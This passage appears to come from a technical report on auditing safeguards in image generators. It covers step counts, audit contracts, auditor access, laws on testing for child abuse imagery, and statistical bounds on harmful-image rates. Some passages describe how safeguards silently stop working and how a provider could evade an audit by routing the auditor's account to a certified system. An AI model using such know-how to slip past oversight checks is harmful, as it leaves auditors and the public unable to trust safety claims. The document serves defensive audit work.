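### Four steps and no safeguard

The enforcement and deployment claims both refer to particular code and weights, so a document has to specify which ones. Yao and Juarez call this document a contract, and theirs covers the weights and the *inference pipeline*, which includes settings such as the number of denoising steps. The step count can determine whether a safeguard acts at all, but a provider might leave it out because they see it as a matter of speed.

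Safety-Guided Flow (SGF), one of the add-ons compared earlier, pushes the estimated clean image away from unsafe content. To protect image quality, its original version does this only in the first 20 percent of the run. Choi and Yoon report that a four-step run therefore has "no modification step at all".

The reason is probably rounding. One fifth of 50 steps is ten, but one fifth of four is 0.8, which rounds down to zero. A sampler that checked the time at the start of each step might have applied the correction once, because the first step starts at the edge of the window. In the four-step case, the code is complete and runs without error, and an auditor who tested it at 50 steps would have seen it work. A contract should therefore list the step numbers at which the constraint acts instead of giving a percentage.

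Choi and Yoon describe the original window's effect on their four-step model as "almost no change" and give no rate of unsafe images. For their main comparison, they extended SGF's correction to the whole run and retuned its strength. VESFlow in the table is their own method, designed for short runs. The figures are the shares of images that an automatic classifier labeled unsafe.

| Model | Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell, nudity | MMA-Diffusion, nudity | Ring-A-Bell, violence |
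|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps | None | 70.9% | 41.7% | 80.8% |
| Four steps | SGF, whole run | 65.8% | 33.0% | 76.0% |
| Four steps | VESFlow | 15.2% | 7.5% | 49.6% |
| Eight steps | None | 64.6% | 66.5% | 82.4% |
| Eight steps | SGF, retuned | 72.2% | 63.2% | 88.4% |
| Eight steps | VESFlow | 26.6% | 5.2% | 42.8% |

Even over the whole run, SGF made little difference with four steps. The share of unsafe images on the Ring-A-Bell nudity set fell from 70.9 to 65.8 percent, which is only four images because the set has 79 prompts. With eight steps, SGF produced six more unsafe images on that set than no safeguard. This could be chance, but Choi and Yoon offer a plausible cause. SGF adds fresh noise after each correction, and a short run has too few later steps to absorb it. When they changed only the rule for adding noise, the unsafe share at eight steps was 81.0, 72.2 or 60.8 percent,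 so the noise rule belongs in the contract too.

Requiring a minimum number of steps would not solve the problem, because methods like SGF tend to improve with more steps while VESFlow lets through more unsafe images. VESFlow also depends heavily on the start of the run. With eight steps, skipping the correction at the first step raised its failure rate on the nudity prompts from 26.6 to 58.2 percent.

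The step count matters less for safeguards in the weights, which apply at every step. Ziv and Sharif compared the usual number of steps with 16 on two models, each with and without a change to the weights that suppresses nudity. In 14 of their 16 comparisons, there was more unsafe output with fewer steps, but most of the increases were small. In one of the larger increases, NudeNet flagged 10.0 percent of images from a protected version of FLUX at 16 steps, up from 8.2 percent at 50.

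Providers have a good reason to cut the number of sampling steps. Yao and Juarez found that going from 20 steps to 10 reduced the time per image by 46.5 percent and the estimated energy by 42.3 percent.

### A sample audit contract

The contract below is for an invented service that uses the barrier method to avoid generating nudity. A *hash* is a short string computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the string.

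| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Weights | SHA-256 hash of every file: denoising network, text encoder, decoder, safety classifier and any LoRA; 16-bit numbers |
| Sampler | Hash of the code; 28 steps at the noise levels in an annex; guidance scale 3.5; no fresh noise after the start |
| Step constraint | Nudity score on the decoded picture; acts at steps 1 to 28 with α = 0.5; allowance of zero after step 28; no image returned if the final score is negative |
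| Harm definition | Realistic picture of a person with exposed genitals, buttocks or female breasts; violence is outside the contract |
| Judge | NudeNet, with version and list of body parts in an annex; threshold 0.2; two trained reviewers decide disputed images |
| Stated rate and use | At most 1 in 1,000 images returned to users in a month of ordinary traffic; at most 1 in 50 on hostile prompts that the auditor keeps secret |
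| Endpoints and users | Public programming interface and web app, all regions and account types; not partner previews or downloaded weights |
| Permitted changes | More servers of the same type; additions to the prompt filter, reported within a day |
| Events that require a new audit | Any other change to the items above; a rate above either limit; a newly published attack that works on the service; twelve months since the last audit |

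The safety claim needs to state the number format as well as the file's hash, because the hash covers only the stored file. A provider can load the certified file and then round the weights to 4-bit numbers to save memory. The hash still matches, but the network no longer computes the same thing.

The safety claim should state the judge's threshold as well as its name. Ziv and Sharif count an image as unsafe if NudeNet finds an explicit body part with a confidence of at least 0.2, whereas Choi and Yoon require a probability above 0.6. The judge should also be a different program from the score that the sampler enforces, because a judge that used the same score would miss the same unsafe images. Choi and Yoon used separate detectors for this reason. If the judge is a commercial AI model, the claim also needs a rule for refusals. When Choi and Yoon used GPT-4o as an additional judge, it refused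 to score some of the unsafe images, and they counted every refusal as unsafe.

The entry for endpoints and users guards against mistaking an audit of the main product for an audit of everything the company runs, a problem Brundage and colleagues describe. They recommend that every certificate state which model version, safety configuration and deployment route it is based on, and what counts as a material change.

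### Strict and tolerant contracts

Yao and Juarez treat a contract as a set $\mathcal{C}$ of permitted systems, where each system $G$ is a pair of weights and pipeline. In their strict version, the set has one member, and any undeclared change is a breach, whatever the motive. A tolerant contract permits several systems. If $r$ is the stated rate, the rate claim then has to hold for the worst of them:

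$$\max_{G \in \mathcal{C}} \; P_G(\text{harmful}) \le r$$

A strict contract is easier to apply because cutting the sampling steps from 50 to four is a breach whether or not it makes the service less safe. The auditor also has only one system to test.

The disadvantage of a fully strict contract is that services change constantly, often for good reasons. A provider that adds a filter rule to block a newly discovered attack would be in breach. It may therefore delay the fix, or report so many harmless breaches that nobody reads the reports. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not yet agreed on which changes should trigger a new certification.

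A tolerant contract avoids these false alarms but requires more evidence because it covers more systems. Permitting three step counts, two samplers and two number formats allows 12 systems, and the provider may choose to run the cheapest. Yao and Juarez mention contracts that would permit expected compression, resizing, prompt rewriting or safety filters, but they tested only strict contracts.

*Concept Corrector* (2025) gives an example of what part of that evidence could be. The method checks the unfinished picture when 80 and 40 percent of the steps remain, and removes an unwanted concept if necessary. The timing of these checks therefore changes with the step count. The paper reports results for several models, step counts and samplers, and concludes that they prove "universal applicability". These results support a contract that lists the tested settings, but not one that permits any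 setting. With four steps, for example, the checks fall at 3.2 and 1.6 steps from the end, so the result depends on how the code rounds these numbers.

A sensible compromise is to be strict about the weights, the sampler and the step constraint, where a small change can disable the safeguard, and to allow a short list of changes elsewhere. The sample contract lets the provider add to the prompt filter but not relax it. Because a stricter filter can hide a broken step constraint, the provider should report block counts from before and after the change.

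After a breach, the auditor's evidence no longer describes the system people use, even if the images are no more harmful than before. Brundage and colleagues propose that a material change should automatically flag or downgrade the certificate until an auditor has reviewed it.

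## What access an auditor needs and which tests the law permits

An auditor who can only send requests to a service cannot check most of the entries in the sample contract, because the weights, the sampler code and the allowance are on the provider's machines. Anyone with an account can request pictures and count how many are harmful, but in many countries it is a crime to make a sexual image of a child, even for a test. An auditor therefore needs the provider's permission to inspect the system and, for some tests, legal authorization from the state.

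### Four levels of access

With *black-box access*, the auditor can only send requests and see outputs. *Step records* are data that the provider saves during sampling, such as the intermediate states, the score at each step and the size of each correction. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect and run the weights and the sampler code. The fourth level, *documents and staff*, covers design papers, release logs, internal test results and interviews with the engineers.

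| Access | Specification claim | Enforcement claim | Deployment claim | Rate claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A harmful image refutes it, if the auditor can compute the score and finds it acceptable | An image outside the safe set refutes this claim or the deployment claim; ordinary images are no evidence | The images come from the live service, but the auditor cannot tell which code made them | Direct evidence, for the requests sent |
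| Step records | The auditor can see which harmful images had an acceptable score | The auditor can check each recorded run, if the records are genuine | Useful only if the auditor can tie a record to a delivered image | The auditor can see how often the constraint had to act |
| White-box | The auditor can search for harmful images that satisfy the constraint | Strongest evidence: the auditor can read the code and run it with the constraint on and off | None | Evidence about the certified system, not about live traffic |
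| Documents and staff | How the provider chose and trained the score | What the code is meant to do, and who can change it | Server lists and routing rules, if the provider is honest | User complaints and counts of blocked images |

An access agreement should name the sampler code. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines white-box access as access to the weights and internal calculations, and classes source code, along with documentation, as "outside-the-box" access. A provider could therefore grant white-box access in this sense by handing over the weights alone, without the sampler code that contains the step constraint.

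### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that an auditor limited to inputs and outputs can try only a tiny share of the possible requests and has to guess which ones matter. Such an auditor also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. A provider that knows the test requests can correct the answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the minimum that every auditor should get, mainly because the evidence definitely comes from the system under audit, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive. Black-box tests also protect trade secrets, still work after the provider changes the model, and are cheap enough to repeat continually. Cen and Alur accept that some audits need more access, such as those checking whether a developer follows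 good practice, but they think full access to the whole development process is often unnecessary.

Casper and colleagues have the better argument about the enforcement claim, because a constraint that isn't triggered leaves no trace in the images, however many ordinary requests an auditor sends. They also note that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. They call that statement unsubstantiated, and it is wrong for a step constraint.

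Cen and Alur's point matters more for the deployment claim. Unlike tests on a copy of the weights and code, requests to the live service reach the system that customers use. But they only show how the service treats the auditor's account. A provider that recognises the account can send the auditor's requests to the certified system and everyone else's to a cheaper one, so the auditor should use accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

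Cen and Alur suggest deciding how much further access an audit needs by treating the audit as a statistical test with a legal presumption. The choice of presumption can decide the result. In the made-up case with the output filter, there is a more than one in three chance that 100 hostile prompts would produce no visible harmful image even with the constraint off. Such a clean result clears the provider if the auditor has to prove that the constraint is missing, but it is far too weak if the provider has to prove that the constraint is working. In that case, the provider also has to offer step records or white-box access.

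### Trade secrets and stolen weights

Providers have good reasons to be cautious about white-box access. Anyone who copies the weights has the most valuable part of the product, and the provider can't get it back. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, list theft, model manipulation and data leaks among the risks of remote audits, and hostile states among the possible attackers. If the model uses a step constraint, someone who obtains the safety score can also search for harmful pictures that it rates as acceptable.

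A provider can reduce these risks by letting the auditor use the weights without being able to copy them, which Casper and colleagues call *de facto white-box access*. The auditor can run any process on the system indirectly, through a programming interface or in a secure room. According to their comparison, this allows every attack, internal analysis and fine-tuning test that full white-box access allows.

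Tlaie and Farrell would prefer audits on the provider's premises but consider them unfeasible for now. For remote audits, they recommend combining confidentiality agreements with technical protections such as secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a processor. On-site audits may be easier for image models than for the large general-purpose models that Tlaie and Farrell discuss. FLUX.2-dev, for example, is about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, so a provider could host it for an audit on a single server in a locked room.

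If the provider controls that server, it can load a special sampler for the audit. The auditor therefore has to compute the hashes independently and compare them with those in the contract. The auditor also needs separate evidence that the live service runs the same files, such as attestation from trusted hardware. A confidentiality agreement can reasonably cover the score and the code, but it should let the auditor publish what access they had and which tests they ran. Casper and colleagues argue that readers can't properly interpret an audit without this information.

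### Images that a tester may not make

The UK is a useful example because its government has described in detail the legal problem testers face. The government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing sexual images of children is illegal even if AI made them. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers any such image that "appears to be a photograph". A 2009 law covers certain images that don't look like photographs, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by generating cartoons instead.

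The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledges that companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether a model can produce this material. It makes the same point about extreme pornography and intimate images of people who have not consented. As a result, developers cannot tell when their safeguards fail.

Some tests of a step constraint carry this risk even if nobody looks at a finished picture. The most informative comparison is to run a hostile prompt with the constraint on and then off, and the second run is the one likely to produce the illegal image. Step records may also be illegal, because the 1978 Act covers stored data that someone can convert into an illegal image, and a decoder converts a latent state into an image. If the constraint acted late, a run that ends in a harmless picture may still leave illegal data in its records.

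Fine-tuning tests, in which an auditor trains a small add-on to see whether a suppressed concept comes back, face an additional obstacle. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt or possess a program for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The section had not taken effect by late August 2026. According to the government's factsheet, it is aimed at offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. But an auditor who deliberately trained an add-on to create such images would be doing what the section describes.

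Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* reports that since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence in the UK to create or request an intimate image of an adult without that person's consent. An auditor could therefore break the law by submitting a prompt, even if the service refuses it. Because the offence depends on consent, the auditor can work with adult volunteers who have agreed in writing to the use of their likeness.

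Most of the sample contract's nudity tests could use pictures of invented adults, which are much less of a problem. The auditor still needs a procedure for stopping and reporting if the model draws someone who looks like a child. *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from the industry group Tech Coalition, likewise recommends agreeing on protocols before testing begins.

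### Authorised testers in the UK

The Crime and Policing Act, which the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* collection dates to 29 April 2026, contains a partial solution. Section 111, in force since 29 June 2026, allows the Secretary of State (the responsible minister) to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence against prosecution.

Section 111 protects a tester only after the minister has made regulations, which need Parliament's approval, and then authorised that tester. The government does not appear to have made the regulations yet. Until it does, an auditor who generates an illegal image has no defence under the section.

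The Act and the memorandum set out the terms that the regulations may include:

- The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, and change, suspend or withdraw it.
- Testers may have to pay fees that cover the government's costs.
- A tester who breaks the conditions may commit a new offence, punishable with a fine.
- Parliament does not vote on individual testers or on the conditions that the minister sets for them.

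The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* lists as examples of future testers AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds abuse images online. The Act doesn't limit authorisation to these groups, so an independent audit firm could qualify. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government plans to set up a group of experts to oversee the testing, prevent leaks of illegal material and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing.

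The defence could cover most of what an audit of a step constraint requires. It applies to activities "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether a technology can create prohibited material, and a comparison run with the constraint off probably qualifies. The offences it covers include possessing illegal images, making or possessing a child abuse image generator, and possessing a "paedophile manual". The Act extends this last offence to advice on creating abuse images, so its inclusion may matter to an auditor who keeps successful attack prompts.

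But the defence covers only the listed UK offences, so it may not help if the provider's servers, and therefore the images, are in another country. These sections also do not require any provider to submit to a test.

The 1978 Act already has a defence for people who work for Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, and for people whom Ofcom engages or who assist it with its online safety work. The *Online Safety Act 2023* added this defence. An auditor engaged by Ofcom could therefore have legal cover that they would lack when working for a provider.

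### Legal risk in the United States

American testers face a similar risk but have no comparable national scheme. Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal researcher at Stanford, explains in Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that companies that want to make their models safer face legal risk if they test them. Arkansas has exempted adversarial testing from its law on possessing abuse material, but this does not protect testers from the stricter federal laws.

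The states are likely to keep legislating. According to Stanford CIS (2025), dozens of recent state laws deal with AI-generated abuse material, and a presidential order against state regulation of AI appears not to affect them. In its *Child Protection Blueprint*, OpenAI asks the states for a "safe harbor", a legal exemption for good-faith work to prevent such material. More state exemptions would help, but auditors would still face legal risk under federal law.

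Pfefferkorn therefore recommends a narrow federal exemption. A quicker alternative would be a public letter from the Department of Justice promising not to prosecute good-faith testers. CyberScoop reports that the department announced a similar policy in 2022, saying it would stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law. A letter would be weaker than a statute, because a later administration could withdraw it.

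An outside auditor also needs the provider's consent. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* warns that researchers who break a company's rules risk losing their access or facing legal action. The rules for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for example, forbid attempts to get around the safeguards. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting security flaws, has drawn up a voluntary framework for companies to protect good-faith AI research. An audit contract can offer the same protection and should explicitly permit undisclosed test accounts, but no company can give permission to commit a crime.

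### Tests that avoid the illegal image

The enforcement claim is the easiest to test lawfully. An auditor with white-box access can replace the safety score with a harmless one, such as a score for the window patch that Gadginmath and colleagues used, and run the rest of the sampler unchanged. If the sampler can't keep a window in place, there is little reason to trust it to block nudity. But passing this test doesn't show that it would, because the straight-line approximation may still fail with a trained safety classifier.

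For the specification claim, an auditor can test the parts of a rule separately. Suppose a provider's rule triggers when a nudity detector and an age estimator both raise an alarm. The auditor can test the nudity detector on pictures of adults and the age estimator on ordinary pictures of clothed children. If each recognises 90 percent of its test pictures, the two together should recognise between 80 and 90 percent of pictures with both features, depending on how much their errors overlap. This assumes that each detector works as well on the illegal pictures as on the legal ones. The auditor can't check that assumption without the illegal pictures, and it could easily be wrong if, for example, the nudity detector was trained mainly on pictures of adults.

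The auditor can also send hostile prompts to the prompt filter with the image model disconnected, so that no images are generated. This measures how often the filter refuses them. It does not test the step constraint, which acts only on prompts that get past the filter.

An organisation with lawful access to a database of known abuse images could gather further indirect evidence by comparing it with the training data. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has such a database with millions of files, which border officers use to scan phones and laptops. According to the factsheet, these scans detect only material already in the database, and a check of training data would have the same limit. Even a model trained on no abuse images may be able to produce them by combining what it has learned from adult nudity and ordinary pictures of children.

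An auditor can also check whether the provider follows recognised precautions. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* introduces a protocol that the institute wrote with Thorn, a child safety organisation. The protocol sets out practical steps for developers and for services that host models. Evidence that a provider took those steps suggests that it was careful, but doesn't show how often its safeguards fail.

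Indirect tests also differ from what offenders do. The Tech Coalition advises testers to imitate real misuse while staying within the law, but real misuse often involves acts the law forbids. According to the factsheet, offenders train off-the-shelf models on large collections of abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the results. The IWF found one web page linking to models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. A lawful test of a hosted service with its safeguards on has little bearing on this kind of misuse, which relies on altered copies outside the provider's control.

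### Powers to demand access

Most outside auditors have no legal right to inspect an image generator, so they depend on the provider's invitation. Regulators have more power, but much of it applies to online platforms or to very large AI models.

In the UK, Ofcom can demand information from the services it regulates. According to Mondaq's review of the online safety reforms, the Online Safety Act covers search services, pornography and platforms where users share content. Ofcom could investigate an AI chatbot over sexualised images because the chatbot was part of a social media platform, but a stand-alone image generator might have been outside its powers. In February 2026 the government announced it would extend the duties on illegal content to chatbot providers. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a law firm's summary of the final Crime and Policing Act, covers the new measures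 on chatbots.

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes the strongest existing audit duty. The largest online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit every year, and Cen and Alur put the maximum fine for non-compliance at 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Tlaie and Farrell note that the auditors get access to source code and all relevant data. The audit can cover an image generator built into one of these platforms, but not a separate company that sells access to an image model.

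Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models under the AI Act. It can demand access to a model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission's guidelines treat a text-to-image model as general-purpose if its training took more than about $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. The original Stable Diffusion is close to that threshold. Its 150,000 processor-hours of training would come to about $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ operations at the full rated speed of a typical processor of the time, though real training runs more slowly. Larger recent models are more likely to qualify.

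For most image models that do qualify, using this power won't establish whether a step constraint works. Their providers have duties on documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data. The AI Act requires only providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and it presumes a model is in that group if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. This ban concerns image generators and gives providers a strong reason to commission audits, but it does not give independent auditors a right of access.

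California's registry of AI auditors can help a customer find an auditor, but it doesn't oblige an image company to give one access. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, but only for developers within the law's scope. State laws on advanced AI commonly set the threshold at $10^{26}$ training operations, more than 500 times the estimate for Stable Diffusion. A law with that threshold could cover a very large general model that also generates images, but would exclude most companies that specialize in image generation.

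## What clean test images prove about the rate of harmful ones

An auditor who sends 10,000 requests and gets no harmful image has good evidence that such images are rare, but not that the service never produces them. A service that makes one harmful image in every 50,000 would pass the same test about four times in five. The auditor can still calculate an upper limit on the rate, but black-box tests can't support a stronger claim about the rate than that limit.

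### Running a rate test

A black-box rate test has five steps:

1. Choose the prompt distribution. The auditor decides what use the test should represent, such as ordinary traffic in one country, and draws prompts at random from a collection that matches it. The provider should not see them in advance.
2. Fix the sample size. The auditor writes down the number of requests and the confidence level before sending the first request.
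3. Generate the images. The auditor sends each prompt once, with a new random seed, and records every refusal.
4. Judge the images. A program or a person compares each one with the contract's definition of harm.
5. Compute the upper limit from the number of images and the number judged harmful.

Step 2 prevents a provider or auditor from repeating the test until it comes out well. Suppose a service makes one harmful image in every 1,000 on average. If the provider may run a 1,000-image test five times and submit the best run, it has a 90 percent chance of submitting one with no harmful images.

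Sending each prompt only once matters because images from the same prompt tend to be all harmful or all clean, as Ziv and Sharif's nudity results showed. Suppose 1 percent of prompts always yield a harmful image and the rest never do. An auditor who makes 100 images from each of 100 prompts will get 10,000 clean images more than one time in three, although the true rate is 1 percent. If the auditor instead made one image from each of 10,000 prompts, a clean result would be practically impossible.

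The auditor also has to decide whether to count requests or images. If a service refuses 9,000 of 10,000 requests and returns a harmless image for each of the other 1,000, then all 10,000 requests passed without a harmful image, but the auditor has only 1,000 harmless images. The sample contract sets its rate per image returned to users, so the sample size is 1,000.

### The zero-failure bound

Let $p$ be the true rate of harmful images. One random image is harmless with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent images are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The higher the rate, the less likely a clean result becomes. At 95 percent confidence, the auditor rules out every rate that would have produced a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate left is the one at which

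$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small.

If the test finds one harmful image, the auditor instead looks for the rate at which zero or one failure would occur 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n + n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1} = 0.05$$

This gives about $4.7/n$. The last column of the table applies each limit to an imaginary service that makes ten million images a day.

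| Images tested | Harmful images found | Upper limit on the rate | Harmful images a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0.030% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.047% | 4,700 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.063% | 6,300 |
| 100,000 | 0 | 0.0030% | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 0 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The auditor needs about three million clean images to support the claim that fewer than one in a million images are harmful, and even that rate would allow up to ten harmful images a day on a service that generates ten million daily.

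These figures are upper limits on the rate of harmful images, not estimates of it. The service in the second row may make no harmful images at all. The 95 percent confidence means that if the rate were above the limit, fewer than one test in 20 would come out this clean. It does not mean that the rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

A test that allows no harmful images also fails many good services. The sample contract allows one harmful image in 1,000 in ordinary traffic, and about 3,000 clean images would support that. A service that produces one in 5,000, a fifth of the allowed rate, would pass this test only 55 percent of the time. If the test used 10,000 images and allowed up to four failures, that service would pass about 95 percent of the time, while a service exactly at the contract's limit would pass less than 3 percent of the time. The larger test costs more,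 but it is fairer to the provider and no easier for a bad service to pass.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These limits assume that the judge recognises every harmful image. If an automatic judge misses 10 percent of them, it flags a harmful image with probability 0.9. A test without flags then limits $0.9\,p$ instead of $p$, and the bound becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{0.9\,n} \approx \frac{3.3}{n}$$

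For 10,000 images, the limit rises from 0.030 to 0.033 percent, or about 3,300 harmful images a day on the imaginary service. Supporting the claim that the rate is below one in a million now takes about 3.3 million images.

The correction is small because this judge is accurate and the auditor knows its accuracy. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge of AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the faulty patterns. The paper concludes that when a judge reports a rate of 0 percent, no limit can be put on the true rate without independent human labels. If an auditor knew that an image judge caught exactly 20 percent of harmful images, a clean test of 10,000 would still be consistent with a harmful rate of 0.15 percent, or 15,000 images a day. An auditor who doesn't know the judge's accuracy can't calculate a limit.

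The auditor measures a judge's accuracy by running it on images that people have already labelled. This is practical for adult nudity, but the auditor has to rely on indirect tests for images that are illegal to possess. If a judge catches 90 of 100 known harmful images, its true catch rate could be as low as 84 percent at 95 percent confidence, and a cautious auditor would use the lower figure.

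False alarms create work for reviewers. A judge that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless images produces about ten false alarms in a test of 10,000 and about 3,000 in a test of three million. If two reviewers each spend a minute on every flagged image, the false alarms in the larger test take them a combined 100 hours. Running the same judge on all of the imaginary service's output would produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

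The auditor might hope to skip the review and correct the total by formula. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest measures the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. If $r$ is the share of violations that the judge catches and $f$ the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags, the measured rate $m$ and the true rate $p$ are related by

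$$m = r\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{m-f}{r-f}$$

In their example, the true rate is 0.1 percent, the judge catches 90 percent of violations, and its false-alarm rate is also 0.1 percent. The measured rate is then about 0.19 percent, nearly twice the true rate, and the formula corrects it to 0.1 percent.

For rarer harms, the formula is too sensitive to errors in $f$. Suppose a service makes no harmful images, and the auditor believes the false-alarm rate is 0.10 percent when it is really 0.11 percent. The formula then gives a harmful rate of about 0.011 percent, or 1,100 nonexistent harmful images a day on the imaginary service. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable with a weak judge, because the denominator is then close to zero. It also points out that reusing a judge's measured accuracy for a different model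 assumes the judge makes the same errors on both. An auditor should therefore recheck the judge after a model change.

When the promised rate is low, people should look at every flagged image to remove false alarms. This review can't recover harmful images that the judge missed. Checking a sample of the unflagged images helps little, because if one image in 10,000 is harmful and the judge catches 90 percent of those, reviewers would have to look at about 100,000 unflagged images to find one that it missed.

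### Which requests the limit covers

The bound applies only to the distribution of prompts the auditor sampled from. If an auditor tests with requests for landscapes and birthday cards, 10,000 clean images support a low rate of harmful images for those kinds of requests. The calculation is valid whichever prompts the auditor chooses, so a test on irrelevant prompts can still produce an impressively low bound.

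*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, on 315 openly toxic prompts. Each refused about 21 percent. Refusals and harmless images together made up 52 percent of outcomes for Nano Banana Pro and 40 percent for Seedream according to the results section, but 60 and 48 percent according to the summary, so these figures are approximate.

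The results also varied widely by subject. Unsafe images exceeded 76 percent for disturbing prompts and 69 percent for violent ones, while as many as 75 percent of outcomes were safe for prompts about intellectual property. A test with more prompts about intellectual property and fewer violent ones would make either generator look safer.

Language and culture can have a similar effect. *Going PLACES* (2026) describes workshops where people from smaller cities in the Global South looked for failures in image models and collected more than 26,000 examples. It argues that safety frameworks are largely calibrated to Western norms and leave users elsewhere exposed. A test in which American raters judge English prompts would not support a claim about how often those users get harmful images.

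*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording a prompt in ordinary ways, with no attempt to defeat the safeguards, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This result is for language models, but it is a good reason to distrust tests of image models that rely on a short list of fixed prompts.

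If the provider gives access to its logs, an auditor can sample images the service actually returned instead of guessing what users ask for. A simple random sample contains few examples of rare harms, so Dobi and colleagues choose items with a probability that depends on how many people saw them and on the risk score from an existing classifier. Every item keeps at least a small chance of selection. They then divide by that probability, so an item ten times as likely to enter the sample counts one tenth as much in the total, and the classifier's scores don't bias the estimate. Pinterest has used this method every day for more than a year.

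Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rate correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, partly because some people don't report harmful content they were looking for. This problem may be worse for an image generator, because the person who receives a harmful image often requested it. A low complaint count is therefore weak evidence for a provider's claimed rate of harmful images.

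### Why misuse needs its own measure

A service can have a low average rate of harmful images and still be easy to abuse. Suppose that one request in 100,000 is a deliberate attempt to get a harmful image, that half of these attempts succeed, and that no other request produces one. The average rate is then one harmful image in 200,000 requests. A random sample of 10,000 requests would contain no harmful images about 95 percent of the time. Yet at ten million requests a day, the service would produce about 50 harmful images daily, and anyone who wanted one would need about two attempts on average.

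The average rate of harmful images is low here only because most requests are harmless. Doubling the number of harmless requests would roughly halve the rate without making the service any harder to abuse. A provider that wants to claim its service resists misuse has to state how often hostile prompts succeed, which is why the sample contract has a separate limit for hostile prompts.

A persistent user may still get a harmful image even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. The sample contract allows one hostile prompt in 50 to succeed. If attempts are independent, a user who makes 150 of them against a service exactly at that limit has a 95 percent chance of getting at least one harmful image. An auditor should therefore report how many attempts it takes to get a harmful image, and whether the service blocks an account after repeated failed attempts.

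Random hostile prompts are also a mild test because they miss failures that adaptive search finds. In adaptive search, a tester uses the result of each attempt to choose the next, so the attempts are not independent draws from a fixed distribution and the zero-failure bound does not apply. Finding nothing after a week of skilled searching is useful evidence, but it does not give a failure rate.

### Extrapolating to failures too rare to see

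Testing the same prompt repeatedly can reveal weaknesses that a single attempt misses. Angell and colleagues asked five language models 313 harmful questions. When they took one answer per question, always choosing the most likely next word, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3 percent of the questions. When they drew 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent.

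False alarms could explain part of the increase. Even if every answer were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would mark about 63 percent of the questions as failures after 10,000 attempts at each. Olmo's figure was much lower, which suggests that the judge wrongly flagged answers less often than that, at least for Olmo. The equivalent experiment for an image model is to run one prompt with thousands of seeds.

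Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use such repeated tests to predict failures that are too rare for a test to contain. For each prompt $x$, they determine the probability $p(x)$ that a random answer is harmful, and convert it into a score:

$$\psi(x) = -\ln\big(-\ln p(x)\big)$$

They then consider $S(\psi)$, the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

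$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\,\psi + b$$

The method fits $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line to larger numbers of prompts.

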